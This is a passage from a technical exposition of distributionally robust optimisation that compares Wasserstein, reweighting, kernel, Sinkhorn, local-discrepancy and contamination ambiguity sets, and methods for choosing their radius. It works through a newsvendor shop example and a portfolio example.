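With several products there may be too many corners to list. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn instead split the cost into its concave pieces $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_K$. For each observation $i$ and piece $k$, the programme must ensure that $\ell_k(\xi)-\lambda\|\xi-\xi_i\|\le s_i$ for every $\xi$. They replace the transport charge $\lambda\|\xi-\xi_i\|$ with a linear charge $z\cdot(\xi-\xi_i)$ that never exceeds it. This requires the dual norm $\|z\|_*$, the largest value of $z\cdot v$ over all moves $v$ of length one, to be at most $\lambda$. The replacement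 is safe because a condition that holds at the lower charge also holds at the real one. Since each piece is concave, a minimax theorem guarantees that some linear charge gives exactly the same answer.

If the pieces are linear, $\ell_k(\xi)=a_k\cdot\xi+b_k$, and the allowed outcomes are those with $C\xi\le d$, the conditions become

$$b_k+a_k\cdot\xi_i+\gamma_{ik}\cdot(d-C\xi_i)\le s_i, \qquad \|C^\top\gamma_{ik}-a_k\|_*\le\lambda, \qquad \gamma_{ik}\ge0.$$

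These are linear if the length of a move is the sum of the changes in its components (the 1-norm) or the largest of them (the ∞-norm). The size of the programme grows with the numbers of observations and pieces but does not depend on the radius.

Before this result, the standard method was a non-convex search with no guarantee of finding the worst case. The improvement is surprising because calculating a Wasserstein distance can be intractable. Kuhn and colleagues note that this is true even for the distance between a uniform distribution on a high-dimensional cube and a distribution with only two outcomes. The reduction avoids this difficulty because it only requires finding a worst-case distribution, which can be simple, rather than checking whether a given continuous distribution is in the ball.

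The number of pieces can still make the programme very large. With 100 observations, the 20-product cost mentioned earlier, which has about a million pieces, would require 105 million sets of conditions. But if the length of a move is also a sum over the products, the opponent's choices for different products separate once moves are penalised, and the programme needs only 4,000 sets. Not every problem separates like this. When a second decision follows the outcome, such as how to reroute deliveries, the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the size of that second problem.

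### The steepest slope as a penalty

Suppose the cost never changes by more than $L(x)$ per unit of movement in the outcome. Moving probability a total distance of $\varepsilon$ can then raise the expected cost by at most $L(x)\,\varepsilon$. This holds for any range of outcomes. If the cost is convex in the outcome and the range has no limits, the bound is exact:

$$\max_{Q\in\mathcal{P}}\mathbb{E}_Q[h(x,\xi)] = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N h(x,\xi_i)+\varepsilon\,L(x),$$

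where $L(x)$ is the steepest slope of the cost in the outcome.

This follows from the dual, which penalises the opponent for each unit of distance it moves an observation. If the penalty per unit is $L(x)$ or more, the opponent gains nothing by moving, so every observation stays where it is and contributes the loss at its recorded value. If the penalty is lower, the opponent gains by moving an observation in the steepest direction. The gain grows without limit as the observation moves further, because the slope of a convex function does not decrease along that direction, and so the upper bound is infinite. The best penalty is therefore $L(x)$.

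The opponent may need extreme distributions to approach the worst case. Kuhn and colleagues give an example with one observation at 0 and a loss of $\max(0,\xi-1)$. The steepest slope is 1, so the worst-case expected loss is $\varepsilon$. To approach it, the opponent moves a probability of $\varepsilon/M$ from 0 to $M$, which uses the full transport allowance of $\varepsilon$ and raises the expected loss by $\varepsilon-\varepsilon/M$. This increase approaches $\varepsilon$ as $M$ grows, but no distribution attains it.

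For the shop, one more customer beyond the stock costs 3 and one fewer costs at most 1. The steepest slope is therefore 3 whatever the order. If demand has no upper limit, the penalty is $3\varepsilon$ for every order, the shop still orders 50, and only the promised cost changes:

$$48+3\varepsilon.$$

With a radius of 5, the guarantee is 63. The opponent can reach this value by raising only the busy day's demand, from 110 to 135.

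Here the robust problem only adds a safety margin to the cost that SAA predicts, so it cannot reduce the shop's regret. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn credit the observation to Vishal Gupta and suggest that it could explain why SAA does surprisingly well in such problems. That seems generous to SAA, because the result shows only that this set cannot improve on the SAA order, and a different set might still do so.

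In a portfolio problem, the slope does depend on the decision. An investor puts a share $x_j$ of their money into asset $j$, where the shares are non-negative and sum to one, and loses $-x\cdot\xi$ if the returns are $\xi$. If the length of a move is the sum of the absolute changes in the returns, the opponent raises the loss most for a given budget by lowering the return of the largest holding. The steepest slope is then the largest share, so the penalty pushes the investor to spread their money across assets.

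Take two assets with average recorded returns of 8 and 5 per cent, and suppose the investor cares only about the expected return. With a share $w$ of at least one half in the first asset, the worst expected return in per cent is

$$5+3w-\varepsilon w.$$

Below a radius of 3 percentage points, the investor puts everything into the first asset. Above it, they split their money equally.

As the radius grows, the portfolio approaches equal shares for any number of assets, because with $m$ assets the largest share is at least $1/m$ and equals $1/m$ only if all shares are equal. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove this limit for investors who also care about CVaR, whether returns are unrestricted or can't fall below −100 per cent. Their simulated portfolios also moved towards equal shares as the radius grew.

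The result depends on treating all assets alike. A norm that assigns the same distance to a one-point drop in the return on a government bond as to a one-point drop in the return on a volatile stock implies that both estimates are equally doubtful. An investor who disagrees can measure each return in units of its own standard error, and a large radius then leads to unequal portfolio weights.

### How the distance, the norm and the range change the penalty

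The distance used so far has type 1, which means that the transport charge is proportional to the length of a move. (Other authors speak of the order of the distance.) For type $p$, the charge is the length to the power $p$, and the distance is the $p$-th root of the lowest total. The dual becomes

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\lambda\varepsilon^p+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\,\sup_{\xi\in\Xi}\big\{h(x,\xi)-\lambda\|\xi-\xi_i\|^p\big\}.$$

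Type 2 penalises long moves disproportionately compared with short ones. Kuhn and colleagues show that a ball of a higher type lies inside the type-1 ball with the same radius, so its worst-case expected loss is never larger than the type-1 ball's.

The type matters most when the cost grows quickly. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give an example in which the outcome is always 0 and the cost is $\xi^2$, so the true expected cost is 0. In a type-1 ball, the opponent can move a probability of $\varepsilon/M$ to a distance of $M$. The expected cost is then

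$$\frac{\varepsilon}{M}\,M^2=\varepsilon M,$$

which grows without limit as $M$ grows. The worst case is infinite for any positive radius, however small. In a type-2 ball, the opponent can move only $\varepsilon^2/M^2$ that far, and the expected cost is $\varepsilon^2$ for every $M$. Gao and Kleywegt turn this into a rule: if outcomes have no limit, the type must be high enough that the cost does not grow faster than the transport charge. For a quadratic cost and the ordinary (Euclidean) length of a move, type 2 also leads to a tractable semidefinite programme.

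Type 2 makes a robust version of the guessing problem possible. For a guess $x$ with squared error as its cost, the dual works out as

$$\left(\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N(x-\xi_i)^2}+\varepsilon\right)^2.$$

The best guess is the sample mean for every radius, so the decision and its regret of $s/N$ again stay the same. For the shop's five demands, increasing the radius from 0 to 5 raises the worst-case squared error from 1,000 to 1,341.

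The shop's order, by contrast, does change under type 2. With no limits on demand, the robust order and promised cost are

$$50+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt3}, \qquad 48+\sqrt3\,\varepsilon.$$

The opponent raises demand on days with a shortage by three times as much as it lowers demand on days with a surplus, so the best reply is to stock a little more. Scarf's rule is a special case. Suppose the ball is centred on a distribution with all the probability on 50, the mean of the five records, and its radius is their standard deviation of 31.6. The ball then contains every distribution whose average squared distance from 50 is at most 1,000. The same formulas, with 0 in place of 48, give Scarf's order of 68.3 and his worst-case cost of 54.8.

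Type ∞ is the other extreme, where no probability may move further than $\varepsilon$. This is classical robust optimisation applied to each observation separately. The next table compares sets with a radius of 5.

| Type | Allowed demand | Order | Promised cost | Average cost on the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No upper limit | 50 | 63 | 48 |
| 1 | 20 to 200 | 50 | 63 | 48 |
| 1 | 20 to 110 | 80 | 59 | 54 |
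| 2 | No limits | 52.9 | 56.7 | 48.6 |
| ∞ | No limits | 52.5 | 55.5 | 48.5 |

The third row differs most from the others. If demand cannot exceed 110, the opponent cannot make the busy day busier and has to turn a quieter day into a busy one. The opponent gains less from this when the order is larger, so the penalty now depends on the order. The shop still orders 50 until the radius reaches 3. At that radius the opponent is just able to move a probability of 0.05 from 50 to 110, which raises the share of busy days to 25 per cent, and the order jumps to 80. It stays at 80 until the radius reaches 13.5, then jumps to 87.5, the order given by classical robust optimisation.

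A limit on outcomes can therefore matter more than the radius. The shop may have set its limit at 110 only because that was its busiest day so far. If it allowed for 200, the order would go back to 50 for every radius up to 18. Shrinking the range never raises the promise. In Kuhn and colleagues' example with a cost of $\max(0,\xi-1)$, capping the outcome at 2 lowers the worst case from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon/2$, because a move from 0 to 2 covers two units of distance but raises the cost by only one.

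The norm matters once the outcome has several components. In the portfolio, the steepest slope is the dual norm of the shares. With the 1-norm, this is the largest share. With Euclidean length, it is the square root of the sum of the squared shares, which falls more gradually as the money is spread. At a radius of 6 percentage points, the investor with two assets then holds 69 per cent of the first and 31 per cent of the second. With the ∞-norm, it is the sum of the shares, which is always one, so the penalty is the same for every portfolio and the investor never diversifies. Under that norm, lowering all returns together uses no more of the radius than lowering one by the same amount, so spreading the money offers no protection against the opponent.

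Cost functions that jump cause a separate difficulty because their steepest slope is infinite. If the shop judged an order of 50 by the chance of running out of stock, the estimate from its records would be 20 per cent. But any positive radius allows the recorded demand of 50 to move just above 50, which raises the worst-case chance to at least 40 per cent. A radius of 5 raises it to 75 per cent.

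### Moving compared with reweighting

Gao and Kleywegt object that reweighting sets allow unseen outcomes either no probability or, with the Burg set, the same maximum probability however extreme they are. A Wasserstein ball allows less probability for outcomes farther from the observations. With a radius of 5, the shop must allow for 200 customers on up to 5.6 per cent of days, but for 1,000 customers on only up to 0.56 per cent.

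Their photographs illustrate the same point about which distributions belong together. The Wasserstein distance from the low-contrast copy is 30.7 to the original and 84.0 to the version that is too dark to see, because restoring the contrast moves grey levels only a short way outwards, whereas darkening the picture moves many of them a long way. A Wasserstein ball around the copy with a radius between these distances contains the original and excludes the dark version, which no Kullback-Leibler set around the copy can do.

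For the shop, the advantage is clearest when the records lack a busy day. Suppose the five recorded demands had been 20, 30, 40, 40 and 50, while the true distribution still puts a fifth on each of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 110. Using SAA, the shop would order 40 and estimate its cost at 12, but the true cost would be 54. No reweighting of those records could close the gap. With no upper limit on demand, a type-1 ball of radius 14 raises the estimate to exactly 54. The true distribution is 14 away from these records, so this is the smallest ball around them that contains it.

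The example also exposes a limitation, however. The order is still 40. The ball has corrected the budget and done nothing about the stock.

The case against reweighting does not hold for every problem. Gao and Kleywegt describe the Wasserstein distance as natural when one distribution is a perturbation of another, as when a camera loses contrast or a shop's demand varies a little from week to week. But sometimes the uncertainty is about how often known events occur. A shop that knows what a match day brings, but not how many there will be, has reason to keep the observed outcomes and vary their probabilities. In a Wasserstein ball, how much probability can move from ordinary days to match days depends on the distance between the two outcomes, which has nothing to do with how uncertain the fixture list is. The Wasserstein approach also requires the user to know the cost of outcomes that have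 never occurred, while reweighting needs only the recorded costs.

### Kernel, Sinkhorn and structured sets

**Maximum mean discrepancy** measures distance with a kernel, a function $k(\xi,\xi')$ that is 1 when two outcomes coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For distributions $P$ and $Q$,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}[k(\xi,\xi')]+\mathbb{E}[k(\zeta,\zeta')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(\xi,\zeta)],$$

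where $\xi$ and $\xi'$ are independent draws from $P$, and $\zeta$ and $\zeta'$ from $Q$. With a bell-shaped kernel whose width is 10 customers, moving the shop's record of 50 to 51 gives a distance of 0.02. Moving it to 150 gives 0.28, and so does moving it to 500. The kernel distance therefore behaves like the Wasserstein distance for short moves and like a phi-divergence for long ones. Since the charge for a long move levels off, the shop's promised cost is infinite unless demand has an upper limit. In return, the distance between the records and the true distribution shrinks at a rate that does not depend on the number of products.

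**Sinkhorn sets** smooth the transport plan. An ordinary worst case piles probability on a few points, such as exactly 110 customers. A Sinkhorn set adds a charge for concentration, equal to $\kappa$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the plan from one that spreads every observation according to a reference distribution $\nu$. In the type-1 dual, a smooth average then replaces the largest value for each observation:

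$$\lambda\kappa\,\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\nu}\!\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{h(x,\xi)-\lambda\|\xi-\xi_i\|}{\lambda\kappa}\right)\right].$$

As $\kappa$ goes to zero, this approaches the largest value over the outcomes that $\nu$ allows. A positive $\kappa$ makes the opponent spread the extra busy days over neighbouring demands, which is more plausible. When the cost has no convenient piecewise form, one can estimate the average by sampling. The user also has to choose $\kappa$ and $\nu$.

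**Sets that use independence** suit outcomes whose components do not influence each other. If a shop sells two unrelated products and has five days of records, it can pair each recorded demand for one with each recorded demand for the other, which gives a centre with 25 outcomes instead of five. The set then gives each product its own transport budget, and the dual has one multiplier per budget. Each budget only has to cover the error in a single product's distribution, which is much easier to estimate than the joint one. But if both products sell well on the same days, the centre itself is wrong, and more data will not correct it. The number of combinations also grows quickly, with 100 records of five products giving ten billion.

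**Local-discrepancy sets** are newer. Papagoudis and Boskos (2026), in *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, divide the range of outcomes into regions and limit how much transport may start in each. An ordinary ball has one budget, which the opponent can spend wherever it hurts most, even if the estimate there is good. In their dual, every region $k$ has its own price $\lambda_k$ and budget $\varepsilon_k$:

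$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\sum_k\lambda_k\varepsilon_k+\frac1N\sum_k\,\sum_{i\text{ in region }k}\,\sup_{\xi\in\Xi}\big\{h(x,\xi)-\lambda_k\|\xi-\xi_i\|\big\}.$$

If demand lies between 20 and 110, the shop could split its budget of 5 into 2 for the four quieter days and 3 for the busy one. The opponent then has too little budget to raise the share of busy days to 25 per cent. The order falls from 80 back to 50, and the promised cost falls from 59 to 54.

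Papagoudis and Boskos tested the idea by placing two fire stations, each responsible for one part of a rectangular city. They simulated 100 data sets of 100 incidents each and chose the budgets so that the local set and the ordinary Wasserstein ball would each contain the true distribution with 70 per cent confidence. The local set led to a lower true expected distance than the ball in 93 of the 100 trials for one station and 68 for the other. These counts do not compare either set with SAA. They also chose the budgets by simulating from a known family of distributions that included the true one, and few users have such knowledge. There is not yet a formula for choosing budgets that guarantee coverage from the data alone.

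**Contamination sets** go directly from full trust in the records to none. They go back to a model that Peter Huber introduced into robust statistics in 1964. The set contains every mixture

$$(1-\theta)\,\hat P_N+\theta R,$$

where $R$ can be any distribution on the allowed outcomes and $\theta$ is the user's degree of distrust. The opponent puts all of $R$ on the most expensive outcome, so the worst case is $1-\theta$ times the average cost plus $\theta$ times the highest possible cost. At $\theta=0$ this is SAA, and at $\theta=1$ it is classical robust optimisation. The change between them need not be gradual. With demand between 20 and 110, the shop orders 50 as long as $\theta$ is below 6.25 per cent and 87.5 as soon as it is above. At 10 per cent, the promised cost is 56.7. The set is easy to explain and needs no distance at all, but like the Burg set it allows the same probability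 on a demand of 51 as on the worst demand the user can imagine.

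## Choosing how large the set should be

After choosing the type of set, a user still has to choose its radius. The right radius depends on whether the user wants the lowest possible out-of-sample cost or an upper bound on that cost that holds with a stated probability, such as 90 per cent.

The two aims differ most clearly when the shop uses a type-1 Wasserstein ball and sets no upper limit on demand. It then orders 50 at every radius ε and promises a cost of 48 + 3ε. The radius therefore doesn't affect the shop's actual cost, but it must be large if the shop wants its promise to hold. The table assumes that the five recorded demands are equally likely, so that one can go through all 3,125 possible five-day samples.

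| Requirement | Smallest radius | Promise from the shop's records |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest out-of-sample cost | 0 | 48 |
| Promise holds for 90% of samples | 15.3 | 94 |
| Ball contains the true distribution for 90% of samples | 22 | 114 |

For 90 per cent reliability the shop has to budget 94 a day for an order that really costs 48.

In most problems the radius also changes the decision. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn simulated an investor choosing among ten assets with 30, 300 or 3,000 past returns. As the radius grew from zero, the out-of-sample cost first fell, then rose. Reliability rose steeply towards 100 per cent near the radius with the lowest cost. They saw this pattern in every simulation but could not prove it. They also warn that choosing the radius to minimise cost can reduce reliability.

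### Containing the whole distribution

The most cautious approach is to make the ball large enough to contain the true distribution with probability $1-\beta$. The two-line coverage proof then applies to every decision. For outcomes with $d$ components and sufficiently light tails, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn derive the radius

$$\varepsilon_N = \left(\frac{\log(c_1/\beta)}{c_2N}\right)^{1/\max(d,2)}$$

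once $N$ is large enough. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the dimension and on how light the tails are. (The case $d=2$ needs a slightly different formula.)

Because of the exponent, the radius shrinks more slowly with sample size in higher dimensions. Halving it takes four times as much data in one dimension, 32 times as much in five and 1,024 times as much in ten.

A grid shows where the exponent comes from. Suppose a shop sells $d$ products, and demand for each, after scaling, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If $N$ records form a regular grid, each side has $N^{1/d}$ records, spaced about $N^{-1/d}$ apart. The true distribution also puts probability in the gaps, and moving that probability to the nearest record means moving it a distance of order $N^{-1/d}$. With ten products, 1,024 records make a grid with only two records per side.

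Kuhn and colleagues note that this rate is essentially the best possible for containing the distribution, so a better proof would not remove the problem. They add that the smallest radius for which the guarantee holds often shrinks much faster. The formula also depends on the data only through the number of records, so two samples of the same size get the same radius even if one varies far more than the other.

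### Bounding only the costs of the available decisions

By the Kantorovich-Rubinstein theorem, a type-1 ball of radius ε contains the true distribution only if the average over the records is within ε of the true average for every function with a slope of at most 1. Most of these functions are irrelevant to the user's problem. A valid guarantee requires accurate averages only for the costs of the decisions that the user might choose.

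For one decision fixed in advance, the average cost in the sample differs from the expected cost by about $s/\sqrt N$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the cost, whether the outcome describes one product or a hundred. Taking the worst case over the ball adds at most the radius times the steepest slope of the cost, so a radius proportional to $1/\sqrt N$ is enough to cover the error.

The user does not fix the decision in advance, so the bound has to hold for all decisions at once. Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, handles this with a grid of $M$ decisions, fine enough that every other decision is within $1/N$ of a point on the grid. The chance of a large error at any one point falls exponentially with $N\varepsilon^2$. Checking $M$ points multiplies the chance of failure by at most $M$, and the radius has to grow only with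 the logarithm of $M$ to make up for it:

$$\varepsilon_N = \sqrt{\frac{\tau\,(t+\log M)}{N}}.$$

Here $e^{-t}$ is roughly the accepted probability of failure, and $\tau$ reflects how spread out the outcomes are. With $k$ decision variables, $\log M$ grows like $k\log N$. Ignoring this logarithm, halving the radius takes four times as much data in any dimension. The true cost may still exceed the worst-case cost over the set by a small amount of order $1/N$.

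Gao's theorem applies to any finite number of records, but its constants are large. For outcomes in a range of width $D$, he takes $\tau = 2D^2$. If the shop's demand lies between 20 and 110, a 95 per cent bound for a single order fixed in advance needs a radius of 98.5 with five records. That is more than the range's width of 90, so the bound is useless. With 100 records the radius is 22, and covering all possible orders raises it to 43. The formula is therefore more useful for deciding how the radius should shrink as records are added than for choosing its size.

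For type 1, the theorem also requires that the cost have a bounded slope and that the outcomes have tails about as light as a normal distribution's. Bounded outcomes always meet the tail condition. Type 2 requires a stronger condition on the distribution.

One of Gao's examples is a newsvendor who predicts each day's order with a weighted sum of several features, such as economic indicators. His radius includes an extra factor, the larger of the two unit costs divided by the smaller, which is 3 for the shop. This factor is needed because demand cannot fall below zero, so the opponent may be unable to use the steepest slope, and the ball may then add less than the radius times that slope. For some linear prediction problems, he obtains a radius that does not depend on the number of features.

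Gao's result also bounds the regret of the robust decision by an amount that shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt N$. SAA's regret shrinks faster in smooth problems, like $1/N$, so this bound gives no reason to expect the robust decision to have a lower cost than SAA's.

### Making the best decision plausible

In *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016) require only that the ball contain some distribution, not necessarily the true one, under which the truly best decision $x^*$ would be optimal. They define the profile function as the distance from the records to the nearest such distribution, and set the radius at, say, the 95 per cent quantile of this distance.

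When guessing a number under squared error, the best guess is the mean $\mu$. The smallest change to the data that makes $\mu$ optimal is to shift all the observations by the same amount until their average is $\mu$. The distance is therefore $|\bar\xi-\mu|$, the error of the sample mean, and the radius is about $1.96\,s/\sqrt N$, where $s$ is now the standard deviation of the outcome. For data with the spread of the shop's five demands, the radius is 27.7 with five records and 6.2 with 100.

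The rate is again $1/\sqrt N$ because the best decision consists of a fixed number of unknowns, whereas a whole distribution has infinitely many.

The required radius can be much smaller as a result. Suppose the shop's records are again 20, 30, 40, 40 and 50, while the true demands are 20, 30, 40, 50 and 110 with equal probability. The set needs a radius of 14 to contain the true distribution, but a radius of only 0.5 to contain one for which the best order, 50, is optimal. That distribution is reached by moving a probability of 0.05 from 40 to 50. At a radius of 0.5, however, the shop still orders 40 and calculates a worst-case cost of 13.5, while the true cost of that order is 54. A radius chosen this way therefore suits someone who wants a plausible decision, but not someone who needs a safe budget.

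For linear and logistic regression, Blanchet and colleagues prove that the robust decision is optimal under some distribution in the ball, so it belongs to the same confidence region as $x^*$. In a high-dimensional version of linear regression, going from 10 to 1,000 predictors increases the radius by only about 45 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. In their experiments, choosing the radius this way performed about as well as cross-validation and avoided solving the problem repeatedly.

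Gao objects that the general theory holds only as $N$ goes to infinity with the dimension fixed, whereas people turn to robust methods when they have few records. The limiting distribution also usually contains unknown quantities that the user has to estimate.

### A chi-squared rule for reweighting sets

Sets that reweight the records have a simpler rule, which comes from a statistical method called empirical likelihood. For the chi-squared set, with $\phi(t)=(t-1)^2$ and the scale used earlier, the radius is

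$$r = \frac{q}{N},$$

where $q$ is a quantile of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. For another smooth measure, multiply by $\phi''(1)/2$. The Kullback-Leibler and Burg radii are therefore half as large.

Divergence radii shrink like $1/N$ and Wasserstein radii like $1/\sqrt N$, but the protection they provide shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$ in both cases. The chi-squared penalty is $\sqrt r$ times the standard deviation, where $r$ is the radius, so a radius of $q/N$ adds $\sqrt q$ standard errors to the average cost.

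One degree of freedom may seem too few for a set with $N$ adjustable weights. It would be too few if the set had to contain the whole distribution. With five possible demands there are four free probabilities, so that would take four degrees of freedom. But the optimal value is a single number. To leading order, SAA's error in estimating it is the error in the average cost of the best decision $x^*$, because re-optimising on the sample changes the value only by an amount of order $1/N$. The penalty covers that error $e$ if $\sqrt r\,s\ge|e|$, or equivalently if

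$$\frac{Ne^2}{s^2}\le Nr.$$

In large samples the left side is the square of one standard normal variable, so it has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, credit Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong with confidence intervals for the optimal value based on this idea. If several decisions are equally good, one degree of freedom may not be enough, because the bound has to cover several errors.

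The 95 per cent quantile, 3.84, gives a two-sided interval with 95 per cent confidence. For an upper bound alone, the 90 per cent quantile, 2.71, gives the same confidence, because half of the intervals that miss the true cost lie above it, and their upper bounds still hold. The next table applies both quantiles to the shop, with each of the five demands making up a fifth of the records.

| Purpose | Quantile | Radius, 5 records | Promise | Radius, 100 records | Promise |
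|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on the optimal value | 2.71 | 0.54 | 63.4 | 0.027 | 57.3 |
| Two-sided interval for it | 3.84 | 0.77 | 64.6 | 0.038 | 57.8 |
| Contain all five probabilities | 9.49 | 1.90 | 67.2 | 0.095 | 59.1 |

With five records, containing all the probabilities gives a promise only 0.3 below that of classical robust optimisation.

No radius helps with the third of five-day samples that lack a busy day.

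A radius that gives the correct guarantee can still lead to an expensive order. With 100 records and a quantile of 2.71, the shop orders about 84. If the five demands are equally likely, this costs an average of 54.8 a day, compared with 48 for an order of 50. The rule returns the order to 50 only when the shop has at least 170 records.

### Tuning the radius for cost

Instead of deriving a radius, a user can try several and see which does best on data left out of the fitting. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give the following recipe for five-fold cross-validation:

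1. List some candidate radii, including zero. They used 28 values from 0 to 0.9.
2. Divide the records into five equal groups.
3. Leave out one group. Solve the robust problem on the other four for every candidate radius, and note which radius gives the lowest average cost on the group left out. Repeat this for each group.
4. Average the five chosen radii and solve the problem once more with that radius, using all the records.

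The hold-out version splits the records once, using 80 per cent for fitting and 20 per cent for testing, and keeps the decision fitted to the 80 per cent. In the portfolio experiment, cross-validation gave a slightly lower out-of-sample cost and considerably higher reliability than hold-out, but took five times as much computing.

A common alternative to steps 3 and 4 is to average the test costs over the groups and then choose the radius with the lowest average. With five records, the difference matters a great deal. Suppose the shop uses a type-1 ball, knows that demand lies between 20 and 110, and leaves out one day at a time. If several orders tie, it takes the smallest.

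| Radius | Average cost on the days left out |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60 |
| Above 0, up to 15 | 77 or more |
| 15 to 22.5 | 63 |
| Above 22.5 | 55.5 |

Averaging the costs first therefore selects a radius above 22.5, at which the shop orders 87.5 regardless of its records. The alternative is to find the best radius for each day and then average the radii. The best radius is zero or close to it for the four ordinary days and just above 22.5 for the busy day. The average is about 4.5, and at that radius the shop orders 80.

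Both versions depend almost entirely on one day. Compared with a radius of zero, the large radius saves 142.5 on the busy day and loses a total of 120 on the other four. The average saving of 4.5 a day has a standard error of about 35. If the five demands are equally likely, the chosen order of 87.5 costs 7.5 a day more than SAA's order of 50.

### Tuning the radius for reliability

To reach a target reliability, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use the bootstrap:

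1. Draw a number of resamples, each with $N$ records, and set aside the records absent from each one. They drew 50.
2. For every resample and every candidate radius, solve the robust problem and note the promised cost. Then calculate the average cost of the chosen decision on the absent records.
3. Take the smallest radius at which the promise is at least this average in the required share of resamples, such as 90 per cent.
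4. Solve the problem with that radius on all the original records.

They tested the recipe with reliability targets of 75 and 90 per cent. The robust portfolios noticeably exceeded both targets, possibly because the resamples overlap. In another test, they kept the SAA portfolio and used the bootstrap to find a constant to add to its predicted cost. This came close to the target, so someone who needs only a reliable budget may do better by adding the constant.

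With a type-1 ball and no limit on demand, the recipe gives the shop a radius of 46 and a promise of 186, when a radius of 15.3 would have been enough. These figures exclude resamples that contain all five days, because those leave no days to test on. The radius is too large mainly because most resamples leave out only one or two days, so the promise has to cover the cost of those individual days, possibly including the busy one, instead of an expected cost. With hundreds of records, each test average covers many days and the problem largely disappears.

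In the portfolio experiment, the radii chosen by all these methods shrank roughly like $1/\sqrt N$. This agrees with the theory for costs and is much faster than the rate required for the set to contain the true distribution of ten returns. A user who tuned a Wasserstein radius on 100 records could therefore start by trying half that radius with 400.

### Reading the radius from a mean-variance frontier

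Gotoh and colleagues think that tuning for average cost alone misses the main benefit of robustness. They study smooth reweighting problems with a penalty in place of a fixed radius. In terms of costs, the problem is

$$\min_x\max_Q\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[h(x,\xi)]-\frac1\delta\,D(Q,\hat P_N)\Big\},$$

where $D$ is the phi-divergence. A larger $\delta$ makes it cheaper for the opponent to change the weights, so it acts like a larger radius, and $\delta=0$ stands for SAA. For small $\delta$, this amounts to minimising the average cost plus $\delta/(2\phi''(1))$ times the variance of the cost.

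Such a penalty moves the decision away from $x^*$ by an amount proportional to $\delta$. The expected cost is flat at its minimum, so it rises only in proportion to $\delta^2$, while the variance, which is generally not flat there, falls in proportion to $\delta$. In the next table, demand follows an exponential distribution with mean 50, and the shop's costs are still 3 and 1.

| Order | Expected cost | Increase | Variance of cost | Decrease |
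|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69.3 (best) | 69.3 | – | 8,069 | – |
| 74.3 | 69.6 | 0.3% | 7,302 | 10% |
| 79.3 | 70.3 | 1.4% | 6,612 | 18% |
| 89.3 | 72.8 | 5.1% | 5,445 | 33% |

The first five extra units buy a tenth off the variance for almost nothing. Later ones are more expensive.

With a finite sample, the expected cost also has a term proportional to $\delta/N$. This term produces the occasional gain over SAA in average cost, which is usually small compared with the fall in variance. Choosing $\delta$ by average cost alone therefore relies on a small effect that is also hard to estimate.

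They recommend plotting the mean of the cost against its variance for a range of $\delta$, which gives a curve called the robust mean-variance frontier. For each resample and each value of $\delta$, the user solves the robust problem and calculates the mean and variance of the decision's cost over all the original records. The user then averages the means and the variances over the resamples, and adds the variance of the means across resamples to the average variance. A reasonable $\delta$ lies just before the point where further cuts in variance begin to raise the mean cost sharply. This choice depends only on the curve's shape, so it is unaffected if the whole curve is too high or too low.

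In one example, Gotoh and colleagues chose a portfolio of ten industries from 50 months of returns and measured results with a utility function. Tuning for the mean alone selected $\delta=0$. Confidence levels of 90, 95 and 99 per cent corresponded to $\delta$ values of 30, 31 and 33, while the frontier suggested values of 2 to 5. Over three later 50-month periods, the high-confidence portfolios had low variance but substantially lower expected utility.

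This comparison puts confidence levels at a slight disadvantage, because the confidence sets had to cover the relative entropy of an entire resampled distribution. For 50 records, that relative entropy is about 0.6, whereas the rule with one degree of freedom gives a Kullback-Leibler radius of 0.027 and would probably have given a much smaller $\delta$.

The user still has to choose a point on the frontier. A firm that trusts its data and can absorb bad days has no reason to give up average performance for less variance.

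The theory assumes a smooth problem without constraints, and the shop's records do not fit that assumption. When the order rises steeply from 50 to 79.4 under the chi-squared set, the average cost rises from 48 to 53.9 and the standard deviation falls from 66.8 to 21.4. A tiny increase in the radius therefore raises the shop's average cost by much more than the theory predicts, which is almost nothing.

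Another option is to start from a budget. Gotoh and colleagues describe a method by Brown, De Giorgi and Sim in which the user sets a target and chooses the largest radius whose guarantee still meets it. If the shop can afford 59 a day and demand lies between 20 and 110, the largest type-1 radius is 5 and the order is 80. This avoids choosing a confidence level, although the choice of target may be just as arbitrary.

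### Signs of a badly chosen radius

Some mistakes are visible without knowing the true distribution:

- Cross-validation may choose a radius of zero by chance. The sign is that the test costs at different radii differ by less than their standard errors, or that another split of the records selects a quite different radius. Repeating the procedure over many splits helps, and so does looking at the variance. A zero that survives this may be correct, since in some problems even a slightly optimistic model has a lower cost than SAA.
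- If the promise holds in every resample, and by a wide margin, the radius is too large for a target of 90 per cent. In Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's simulations, the out-of-sample cost was already rising by the time reliability levelled off near 100 per cent. The user can reduce the radius until the promise fails about as often as intended.
- A decision that stays the same when the user removes or changes several records no longer depends on the data. The shop's order of 87.5 is an example, and so is a portfolio with equal shares in every asset. Such a decision may still be sensible, but the data did not select it.
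- If the decision changes with the data but not with the radius, as with the shop's type-1 ball without a limit on demand, tuning can alter only the promise.

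## Checking whether the robust decision does better

A shop that has chosen a set and a radius still doesn't know whether the robust order costs less than SAA's. It can hardly find out from its own records, because either method may be lucky on a single data set. Most researchers therefore use simulations. They choose a true distribution, draw many data sets from it, apply each method to all of them, and calculate the true cost of the resulting decisions.

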